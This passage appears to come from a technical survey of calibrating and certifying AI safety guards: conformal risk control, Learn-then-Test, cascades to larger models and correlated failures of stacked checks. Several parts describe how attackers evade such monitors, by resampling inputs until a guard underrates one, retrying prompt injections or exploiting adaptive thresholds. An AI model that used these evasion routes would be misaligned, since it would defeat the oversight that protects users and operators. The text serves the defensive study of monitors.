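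The average can still depend on how much data the engineer has. If reviewers label 10 messages of a new kind and find none harmful, the best single estimate of the harmful share is zero, and it is still zero after 100 harmless messages. But if the engineer began by treating every possible share as equally likely, the average is 1/12 (0.083) after 10 messages and 1/102 (0.0098) after 100. With a threshold of 0.02, the service should block the next such message after 10 labels but pass it after 100, whereas a rule that used only the best single estimate would pass it both times.

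Spread matters if the service can get more information. Suppose it could learn whether the true share is 0 or 60%. Half the time it would pass the message at no cost, and half the time it would block it at an expected cost of 0.4. The average cost would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, so the information is worth up to 0.5 per message. For the kind with a known 30% share, there is nothing more to learn about the share, but sending a message to a stronger check could still help with either kind.

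Spread also matters when losses are not proportional to the number of mistakes. Suppose a service passes 100 messages of one kind and can tolerate at most 40 misses. If the harmful share for that kind is known to be 30%, the chance of more than 40 misses is about 1%. If the share is equally likely to be 0 or 60%, the chance is about 50%, even though the expected number of misses is 30 in both cases.

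Finally, the spread of scoring errors matters if someone selects cases by their scores. An attacker who rewrites a message 100 times and sends the lowest-scoring version will tend to send one that the guard underrates, and this error tends to be larger when the scores are noisier. Training a model against a reward model selects for the reward model's errors in the same way.

### Conformal risk control

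Many operators cannot say how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one answered request for a weapon. They may find it easier to set a limit, such as missing at most 1% of harmful messages. The guard's scores then only need to rank messages well and don't need to be calibrated, because the engineer finds the threshold directly from labelled examples.

Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the tool gets stricter. Let $\hat R(t)$ be the average loss on $n$ labelled examples at threshold $t$, and let $\alpha$ be the limit. The engineer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

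$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$. The extra $1/(n+1)$ comes from counting the next example as a loss before its outcome is known. The guarantee holds for any number of examples and any scoring model, provided the labelled examples and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely.

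For misses, the condition becomes $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $k$ is the number of misses among $n$ harmful examples. With a limit of 1%, the engineer can allow no misses among 99 examples and at most two among 299.

This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can still exceed the limit. With 99 independent examples and no tied scores, the chosen threshold has a 37% chance of having a true miss rate above 1%. With 299 examples and two permitted misses, the chance is 42%. The average stays within the limit because other calibration sets give stricter thresholds than necessary.

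### Learn-then-Test and the 299 examples

Learn-then-Test, from the same line of work, controls the chance that the engineer ends up with a bad threshold. For each candidate setting, the engineer tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit, and uses only settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. If a guard's true miss rate were exactly $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ independent harmful examples would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. To certify the guard with confidence $1-\delta$, this must be no larger than $\delta$, so

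$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, an engineer needs 299 harmful examples with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. Conformal risk control allows two misses among 299 examples, so the stronger 95% confidence guarantee requires about twice as much data when there are two misses.

A good guard will often fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no misses among 299 examples is only 22%. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples an engineer needs for a reasonable chance of passing such a test. With an error limit of 10%, a true error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, an 80% chance of certification takes 179 examples. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 languages or types of harm, takes 450 examples per group. If the true error rate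 is 9%, it takes 13,407 per group. The number of examples needed per group therefore depends much more on how far the true error rate is below the limit than on the number of groups.

Testing many settings also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. For thresholds, the engineer can avoid correcting for this by testing them in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. If the settings have no natural order, each needs a stricter test. With 20 settings, a simple correction divides $\delta$ by 20, which raises the number of examples needed from 299 to 597.

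### False alarms in email screening

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied a related method to email screening. It compares a new email's suspicion score $s(x)$ with the scores of $n$ legitimate emails:

$$\text{p-value}(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

A legitimate email has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less. Bista and colleagues use 2,000 calibration emails, so at this threshold the system flags a message if no more than 19 of those emails scored as high. They also propose a graded response in which an analyst reviews emails with p-values of 0.10 or below, a specialist sees those at 0.01 or below, and the system automatically blocks those at 0.005 or below. On average, it will block at most 0.5% of legitimate emails.

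They compared this with a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. The limit on false alarms was 1%.

| Scoring model | Different scores used | False alarms, ordinary → conformal | Phishing and spam caught, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
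| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept all three models within the limit, but it caught far fewer emails with GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many emails were tied, and the engineer had to flag all of a large tied group or none of it. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness produced 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms. Temperature scaling could not help because it leaves the same emails tied.

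The finite-sample correction probably explains little of Claude's improvement. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone would rarely turn a 1% false-alarm rate into 4%. More likely, the ordinary threshold fell on a score that many emails shared, and the system flagged all of them. If so, moving the ordinary threshold up to the next score might have worked as well. The study also gives no guarantee about missed phishing, since its calibration set contains only legitimate emails.

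### Certifying a judge that has no score

A service may also use a general-purpose language model as a guard, with a system prompt that tells it what to block. The guard often returns only "block" or "allow", which leaves no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the system prompt instead. Their first method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and tests each on separate attacks using Learn-then-Test. It then picks the certified prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs, or returns none if no prompt is certified. Their second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the test results. Reusing the same test data would normally invalidate the guarantee, so CRISP reveals only limited information about each result and stops when its allowance runs out.

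CPS and CRISP were tested with two judges, two sets of prompt injections, and limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, all at 90% confidence. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new test data. CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all 12. These limits are loose for a safety tool. With 20 candidate prompts, certifying a 1% miss rate at 90% confidence would take at least 528 attacks with no misses.

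A strict limit may not be worth adopting even if the service can meet it. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in documents, CRISP with GPT-4o-mini missed 20% of attacks and passed 86% of harmless inputs under the 30% limit. Under the 10% limit, it missed only 2% of attacks but passed only 58% of harmless inputs. If 1% of a service's inputs are attacks, the stricter prompt stops 18 more attacks in every 10,000 inputs and blocks about 2,770 more harmless ones, or 154 for each extra attack stopped. This exceeds the earlier cost ratio of 50 to 1, so the service should prefer the looser prompt. Every error limit implies a ratio of false blocks to attacks stopped, which is worth calculating before adopting the limit.

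### Value-filtered decoding

A guard can also act while a model is generating a response. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate the value $V_t$, the probability that the finished response will be safe given the text up to token $t$. Before adding each token, the method draws several candidates from the model and takes the first whose value is at least $c$. If none qualifies, it takes the candidate with the highest value. The model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

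The threshold $c$ limits unnecessary interventions, in which the filter changes a response that would have been safe anyway. Suppose a response to some prompt starts with a 0.9 chance of being safe, and the value later falls to 0.3. The odds of an unsafe ending have gone from 1/9 to 7/3, a factor of 21. By Bayes' rule, the text so far is 21 times as likely among unsafe responses as among safe ones. Among safe responses, this likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, and Ville's inequality then says that the chance of it ever reaching 21 is at most 1/21. A filter with $c = 0.3$ would therefore disturb at most 4.8% of safe responses to that prompt. If $q$ is the initial chance of a safe response, the general bound for one prompt is

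$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This proof assumes the true value is known, but the probe only estimates it. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set $c$ by applying a conformal procedure to responses known to be safe. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the chosen limit.

The paper compares the filter with a graded alternative that multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$. Errors in the estimated value affect the filter only if they move a token across the threshold $c$, while every error affects the graded method. With $\lambda = 10$ and errors of up to 0.1, the graded method can move up to 46% of the probability to the wrong tokens. The filter would move none if every token's value were more than 0.1 from $c$, but it could do worse than the graded method if many values were close to $c$.

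In one experiment, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on a second and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. The graded method reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. When Einbinder and colleagues added noise to the estimated values, the filter did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. But in these tests they set the limit on unnecessary interventions to 45%, 85% and 65%, so the filter could alter a large share of safe responses. The results are good evidence that filtering makes responses safer, but they provide little evidence about what it achieves under a strict limit.

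The same language model also labelled the responses used to train the probe and judged the final results, so some of the improvement may come from matching that model's judgments. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) has a more serious version of this problem. It certifies settings for a method that rewrites unsafe passages, but it defines a response's risk as one minus the guard's own probability that the response is safe. An unsafe response that the guard confidently rates as safe therefore counts as almost no risk. A certificate can limit actual harm only if its labels come from a source more reliable than the guard.

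### A margin that depends on the data

An engineer can also add a safety margin to a threshold and shrink it as evidence accumulates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, analyse a controller that estimates the risk of each possible action and allows only those below a threshold. With $n$ independent labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an estimated rate, with confidence $1-\delta$, to

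$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a risk estimate can be too low by up to $\epsilon$, a controller that must keep the true risk below $\tau$ should set its threshold at $\tau - \epsilon$. For $\tau = 0.25$ and 95% confidence, the threshold would be 0.11 with 100 examples, 0.21 with 1,000 and 0.24 with 10,000.

The formula is too cautious for rare events. With a limit of 0.02, the margin alone would use up the limit until the engineer had more than 4,600 examples. The exact calculation behind Learn-then-Test needs only 149 examples if none is a violation. The relevant $n$ is the number of examples similar to the current case, not the size of the whole dataset. Ten thousand English messages barely reduce the uncertainty about a Swahili one, which is another reason to measure data support.

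Liu, Chen and colleagues set thresholds by hand in their experiments, which simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation, and did not test a margin that changes with the data. With a fixed threshold of 0.25, simulated adult patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% under an ordinary reinforcement learning controller, but the patients also spent more time with dangerously low blood sugar (4.2% against 2.2%).

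### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data, which is a serious weakness for safety tools. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that this weakness can matter even in a controlled test. Gao trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, then used 100 harmless calibration cases to set a threshold for a false-alarm limit of 10%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate was 8.9%, but on new user tasks the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%.

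If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from the same source, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. Gao concludes that the two sets differed. Some of the excess may also come from dependence between cases, because they belonged to only four groups of tasks and alarms were concentrated in some of them. Either a difference between the sets or dependence between cases would violate the assumptions behind the guarantee.

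Gao distinguishes this problem from having too few examples. A test of web-browsing agents had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. A 10% limit needs at least 29 and a 5% limit needs at least 59, so no threshold could be certified for either limit. More cases of the same kind would fix that shortage, but fixing the threshold that gave 18.7% required calibration cases that resembled the new tasks.

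Even with plenty of the right data, a tool may not be useful, because harmful and harmless cases may overlap at the extreme scores where a strict threshold lies. Another of Gao's probes scored an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but with a threshold that limited false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

Engineers must also count errors in the right unit when they calibrate a threshold. If a guard checks an agent at ten steps and has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. To limit false alarms per task, engineers should calibrate on the highest score in each task.

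Bista and colleagues note that if the distributions of legitimate inputs in calibration and deployment differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), the false-alarm limit rises from $\alpha$ to at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. With a distance of 0.05, a 1% limit could rise to 6%. However, engineers rarely know $\varepsilon$.

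The objection is stronger for misses than for false alarms. Ordinary users don't usually change their messages to trigger a guard, and recent harmless traffic is easy to collect. Attackers, however, look for inputs the guard misses. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker send up to 100 variants of each injection. Against a prompt from MIPROv2, an ordinary prompt optimiser, the attacker succeeded 80% of the time within 40 tries. The CRISP prompt certified at 10% kept the success rate at or below 7% through 100 tries, but it passed only 58% of harmless inputs. Its certificate also does not cover repeated attempts.

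### Adjusting the threshold during use

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. The tool has a strictness setting $\lambda$ and updates it after every decision:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss that the operator observes, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size. The tool becomes stricter after a loss and slightly more permissive after a success. Adding up $T$ updates gives

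$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

Suppose losses never happen once $\lambda$ reaches some level $\bar\lambda$. Then if $\lambda$ starts below $\bar\lambda + \eta$, it never rises above that value, so the last term has an upper bound that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The argument uses no probabilities and holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this rule to restrain an AI agent. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the method penalises an action by how much its scores differ from those of a safe default action. The setting $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty. In a text game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of ethical choices, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates over 100 steps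 were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as without the penalty. The method also stayed close to its targets with a coding agent instructed to insert security flaws.

This answers the objection about changing inputs, but only for losses that someone observes. Usually nobody notices when the guard misses a harmful message. The operator would record no loss and $\lambda$ would fall, so confident misses would make the guard more permissive. Reviewers could audit a random 1% of passed messages and count each miss they find as 100, which gives the right average. But $\lambda$ would then move in large jumps, and the realised rate would take much longer to settle near the target.

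The rule also controls only the long-run average. With a target of 1%, 99 successes offset one loss, so a patient attacker can send harmless messages until the guard becomes less strict. Even if losses average 1%, they could be the most harmful cases. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It is better suited to limiting false alarms, because wrongly blocked users can complain and the service can always eliminate false alarms by blocking nothing.

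## Escalating uncertain cases and passing confidence along a chain

Before passing or blocking a message, a service can send it to a stronger check, such as a larger model or a person, if the result is likely to be worth the extra cost.

### Pass, review or block

Suppose that a false block has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 50, and a review has a loss of 0.3 and always gives the right answer. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the expected loss is $50p$ for passing, $1-p$ for blocking and 0.3 for reviewing. Passing is better than reviewing when $p$ is below 0.006 ($50p < 0.3$), and blocking is better than reviewing when $p$ is above 0.7 ($1-p < 0.3$). Between 0.006 and 0.7, the service should review.

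Review is most useful near 0.02, the old threshold between passing and blocking. Either action has an expected loss of about 0.98 there, and review reduces it by 0.68. The lower limit for review can require reviewing a lot of messages, though. If 1% of messages are harmful and the guard can't tell them from the harmless ones, every message has a 0.01 probability of being harmful, which is above the lower limit, so the service should review all of them.

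Reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the upper limit for review far more than it raises the lower one. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful messages and blocks 5% of harmless ones, the expected cost of a review becomes $0.3 + 5p + 0.05(1-p)$. The service should then review messages when $p$ is between about 0.008 and 0.11. At $p = 0.3$, it should block the message, at an expected cost of 0.7. The expected cost of a review would be about 1.8, mostly from harmful messages that the reviewer lets through.

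Reviewers also have limited time. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, note that capping the share of cases sent to a second model is equivalent to raising the price per call. An engineer can therefore raise the review cost in the formula until reviewers can handle the number of escalated cases. With a perfect reviewer, doubling the cost to 0.6 narrows the escalation range to between 0.012 and 0.4.

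The same reasoning works with more than three actions. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI agent that can run a step directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person for approval. For each step, the method picks the option with the lowest expected loss, given the chance of failure and the damage a failure would do. In a simulation with equal compute, 7.0% of tasks had a seriously harmful side effect under this method, compared with 14.8% when the strongest checks went to the steps most likely to fail. A simpler rule, which ranked steps by the probability of failure times the damage, lowered the rate to 5.8% but needed human approval for 12.6% of steps instead of 8.7%. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, so it can only compare ways of allocating checks.

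### Sending a probe's uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a check that needs little compute on every case, then runs a check that needs more compute on some of them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built one to find conversations that could lead to significant harm. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scores every conversation. The system sends the $k$% of conversations with scores closest to the median to a second language model and averages the two scores. The other conversations keep the probe's score.

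The probe uses about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized monitor, so the second model accounts for almost all of the cascade's computation. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor did as well reading only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was most uncertain as it did reading all of them. When the second model was a better monitor than the probe, the cascade typically matched its performance with a half to a third of the computation. The cascade did not beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that read every conversation.

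Neither the probe nor the language model would be adequate alone. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. A first filter can accept many more false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check.

McKenzie and colleagues measured uncertainty by distance from the median score because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, so 0.5 was not the score at which it was most often wrong. This is reasonable for their test sets, which were half high-stakes, but it would fail in most services. If 1% of messages are harmful, the median message is harmless, and a probe that ranks well will have its doubtful cases near the 99th percentile. Sending the middle 20% of messages to a larger model would check almost none of those cases. The service should instead send messages whose scores correspond to probabilities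 between its two limits, which requires calibration.

A cascade also cannot catch a harmful message that the first model confidently passes, because the second model never receives it. Suppose a probe confidently passes 6% of harmful messages, sends 40% to a second model for review and blocks the rest. Even if the second model makes no mistakes, the cascade still misses 6% of harmful messages. Lowering that rate requires a better probe or a better way of choosing which messages to send for review.

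### When a second opinion helps

An uncertain first model is a reason to ask a second one only if the second is more likely to be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, to minimise errors plus the cost of calls, a cascade should call the second model when

$$P(\text{second model right}) - P(\text{first model right}) > \text{cost of the call}.$$

Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right about one message and the second model has a 55% chance. Asking the second model would cost money and make the answer less likely to be right. For another message the chances are 80% and 99%, so asking the second model would raise the chance of a right answer by 19 percentage points. A rule based on the first model's uncertainty would send the 60% message first, even though only the other message benefits from being sent.

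The first model's confidence is enough to decide which cases to escalate if the second model's accuracy is the same on every input. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) identifies this case with Chow's rule, a classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence can work poorly when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are wrong, or when the inputs differ from the training data. A larger model may also judge the nurse's question about insulin no better than the first model did if it reads only the same ambiguous sentence.

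Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a cascade to predict this difference directly. They call the second model the expert and define the delegation value of an input $x$ with true label $y$ as

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x).$$

If a message is harmful, and the probe gives it a 0.3 probability of harm and the expert gives it 0.9, the value is +0.6. If the message is harmless, the same two scores give −0.6. Nobody knows the label when the message arrives, so the method has to learn to predict the value:

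1. Run the probe and the expert on labelled examples and compute $v$ for each.
2. Train a second probe on the same activations to predict $v$.
3. On separate examples, discard any threshold for which another performs at least as well with fewer calls.
4. Use Learn-then-Test to find thresholds that keep calls within the budget, and choose the best performer among them.

The system calls the expert when the predicted value exceeds the threshold, and the expert's score replaces the probe's. It can decide about each message as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' method ranks a batch of messages.

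Two cases illustrate the difference, both with a budget of 20% and batches of 128. In the first, a medical assistant received an MRI report of a wrist with cysts and a partly torn ligament. The correct label was low-stakes, and the probe gave only a 0.051 probability of high stakes. That score was still close enough to the median to rank 24th of 128 for uncertainty, so the older rule called the expert, which was nearly certain that the report was high-stakes. Even averaging the two scores gives 0.53, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one at a threshold of 0.5. The second probe predicted that calling the expert had a value of −0.66 (the true value was −0.95), so the new method kept the original answer.

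In the second case, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the chatbot explained how to puncture a tyre. The first probe wrongly classified this as low-stakes with near certainty. The case ranked 100th for uncertainty, so the older rule, which selects cases by uncertainty and can't catch confident mistakes, did not escalate it. The second probe predicted that the expert would help, and the expert gave the right answer with near certainty.

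#### Results with a strong expert

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues used: Anthropic HH (conversations about harm), MTSamples (clinical notes), MTS-Dialog (conversations between doctors and patients) and ToolACE (interactions in which a model uses software tools). Both probes read activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and the strong expert was Gemma-3-27B. The researchers compared performance by accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes input scores above a random low-stakes one.

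With a budget of 35%, the new method beat the uncertainty rule by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points. Most of this gain came from choosing better cases, since ranking by predicted value still gained 3.8 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points when both methods ranked batches and made the same number of calls. The advantage also remained when both methods combined the scores the same way.

The results by dataset, with a 20% budget, show where the calls went:

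| Dataset | Average value, all inputs | Chosen by predicted value: share, average value | Chosen by uncertainty: share, average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | +0.238 | 31.8%, +0.470 | 11.4%, +0.485 |
| MTSamples | +0.102 | 8.0%, +0.381 | 14.5%, +0.122 |
| MTS-Dialog | +0.140 | 31.5%, +0.253 | 11.3%, +0.334 |
| ToolACE | +0.093 | 7.5%, +0.302 | 35.3%, +0.163 |

Under the uncertainty rule, most calls to the expert were on ToolACE, the dataset where the expert helped least on average. When the datasets are weighted by size, choosing calls by predicted value raised the probability of the correct label by roughly 0.068 per input, with calls on 17% of inputs, while choosing them by uncertainty would have raised it by about 0.043, with calls on 20%.

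Some of the gain may come from extra data. Pona and colleagues trained the first probe on synthetic conversations, but the second on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 such examples improved an ordinary probe. A fairer comparison would also retrain the first probe on the 1,380 examples and then apply the uncertainty rule. The second probe's predictions also had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true value of calling the strong expert, so it can help on average and still miss many useful calls.

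The delegation value also gives equal weight to improvements of the same size. Raising the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.5 for a harmful message counts as much as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 for a harmless one. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, an engineer should instead train the second probe to predict the expected reduction in damage from both kinds of error.

#### When the expert is weak

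Pona and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-1B as the expert. This model was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets, with mean values between −0.10 and −0.29, but the second probe still found inputs on which the expert helped. The chosen inputs had average values of +0.23 in Anthropic HH and ToolACE, +0.11 in MTS-Dialog and +0.06 in MTSamples, though the MTSamples result was negative in one of three training runs. With a 35% budget, the method beat the uncertainty rule by 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 accuracy points.

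The method also stopped calling the expert once calls no longer helped. Given a budget of 80%, it used only about 35%, while the uncertainty rule used all 80% and performed worse. If a system has to use its whole budget and the expert's answer always replaces the probe's, raising the budget eventually reduces performance to that of the expert alone. Averaging the two scores limits this decline, but the system still makes useless calls.

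The same method can guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of a budget. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence and tried 500 random splits of the data with the strong expert. The chosen threshold fell short of 80% in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they accepted any threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration data. However, the method called the expert on 45% of inputs instead of 21%, and in about a third of trials it could not certify any threshold.

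#### Improving the first model's confidence

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, instead retrain the small model so that its uncertainty better predicts its errors. Their training loss rewards high confidence when the small model is right and pushes it towards equal probabilities for every answer when it is wrong. The method assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, so that asking the large model never makes an answer worse. The wrist report violates that assumption. The method therefore suits a cascade whose second model is better almost everywhere, while delegation value is safer if the second model has weaknesses of its own.

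### Learning from reviewers' answers

A human review also produces a label, which the service can use to improve the first check. But retraining on these labels changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer be valid. The reviewed cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because the system selected them for being uncertain.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called CARE. CARE learns how human answers differ from the model's, applies those corrections to similar cases, and recalibrates with weights that account for how it chose the cases. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with.

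CARE separates four sources of error and uses a different remedy for each. It sends intrinsically ambiguous cases to a person, corrects systematic bias, requests answers on the cases it would learn most from, and uses calibration to limit the errors that remain from imperfect learning. For example, answers to a few hundred Swahili questions might make most later reviews of Swahili unnecessary. CARE's guarantee assumes that the human reviewer is always right, which is a strong assumption because tired moderators make mistakes.

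### What should travel with a score

When one component passes a score to another, the number can keep its value and lose its meaning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe three ways this happens:

- The meaning of the number changes. A guard reports 0.96 confidence in its verdict of "safe", and the next component reads 0.96 as the probability of harm.
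- The number becomes attached to a different object. A service treats confidence that a prompt is safe as confidence that the response is safe.
- A component uses the number for a decision that it cannot support. A probe's score may rank messages well, but a steering tool then multiplies its push by that score as though it were a calibrated probability.

Better calibration would make the probe's score safe to multiply by, but it would not prevent the other two errors. Xia and colleagues recommend passing on what the score is about, where it came from and what it is for. A safety tool can do this with a short confidence record. For the Swahili question about paracetamol, it might look like this, with invented values:

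| Field | Example | What the next component learns |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.96 probability that this message is harmful | Which action to take if the rest of the record is sound |
| Resampling spread | 0.91 to 0.98 across refitted detectors | Whether the score depends on one particular fit |
| Calibration set and date | 4,000 English chat messages, March 2026 | Whether the probability applies to this traffic and this model version |
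| Data-support score | Less familiar than 99% of reference messages | How far to trust the estimate for this input |
| Validity tests | Flagged 40% of harmless questions about overdoses | Whether the detector measures the intended property |

The three-action rule would block the message based on the estimate alone. The rest of the record is a good reason to have someone review it instead, preferably someone who reads Swahili. The narrow spread isn't reassuring, because every refitted detector learned from the same English messages.

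*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the standard theory treats the expert's ability as fixed, but people get tired and developers update models. A record should therefore include the dates when the reviewer's accuracy and the detector's calibration were measured.

Most of the record is easy to keep. The calibration details and validity tests belong to the tool, so a service can store them once under a version number and send only the estimate, spread and support score with each message. Getting the next component to use this information is harder. Xia and colleagues point out that components can easily pass along a single number but need an interface designed for richer information. They also argue that a score probably shouldn't control an action once its source or scope has been lost. A simple default would be to send such cases to review.

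### Errors that two checks share

Engineers often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of harmful messages, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss only 1%. This is correct only if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks on the same input:

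$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, two checks that each miss 10% will both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, 55 get past both checks instead of the expected 10. The second check is still useful, but it catches 45 of the 100 messages that the first one missed, half as many as the engineer was counting on.

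Errors can be correlated even when the checks have nothing in common, because some messages are hard for any check. Suppose each check misses 5% of easy harmful messages and 55% of hard ones, and one harmful message in ten is hard. Each check misses 10% of harmful messages overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss 1%. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 3.25%. Buying the second check from another company may not help much, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites evidence that models from different vendors often share errors.

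Assuming that safety techniques fail independently causes a larger error when more of them are stacked. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that five of them all fail together is one in ten billion. But if a single cause defeats them all once in a thousand times, the true chance is at least one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. Safety engineers in other fields call this common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) gives the same warning about multiplying failure rates for the protective systems around particle detectors.

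The safest approach is to test the checks together, by running both on the same harmful messages and counting how many get past both. Showing with 95% confidence that the two together miss less than 1% takes 299 messages with no joint misses. Testing each check separately needs fewer messages, since 29 with no misses are enough to show with 95% confidence that a check misses less than 10%. But multiplying the two 10% limits to get 1% assumes that the checks' misses are independent.

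Dependence also matters when every stage has to be right, as when a system must find a document, extract a fact and then use it correctly. If three stages are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, the whole chain is 72.9% reliable. *PASC* (2026) gives this figure as a maximum, but the chain can be up to 90% reliable if the stages tend to fail on the same inputs, and as little as 70% if they fail on different ones. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability at each stage depends on earlier ones. This can account for shared errors only if someone estimates those dependencies from cases that went through the whole chain.

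### Discounting the same uncertainty twice

Components can also correct for the same problem more than once. Suppose a detector gives an input a 0.9 probability of needing steering, but halves its output to 0.45 because the input is unfamiliar. The steering tool then runs its own check for unfamiliar inputs and halves the strength again. If 45% of full strength was right, the model gets only 22.5%. A third component with the same rule would reduce it to about 11%.

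The same mistake can let a harmful message through. Suppose a guard scores a message at 0.02, and a calibration step correctly halves this because the guard is known to overstate small risks. At 0.01, the service should review the message, since passing it has an expected loss of 0.5 and reviewing it has a loss of 0.3. If the next component applies the same correction again, the probability falls to 0.005, the expected loss from passing falls to 0.25, and the service passes the message.

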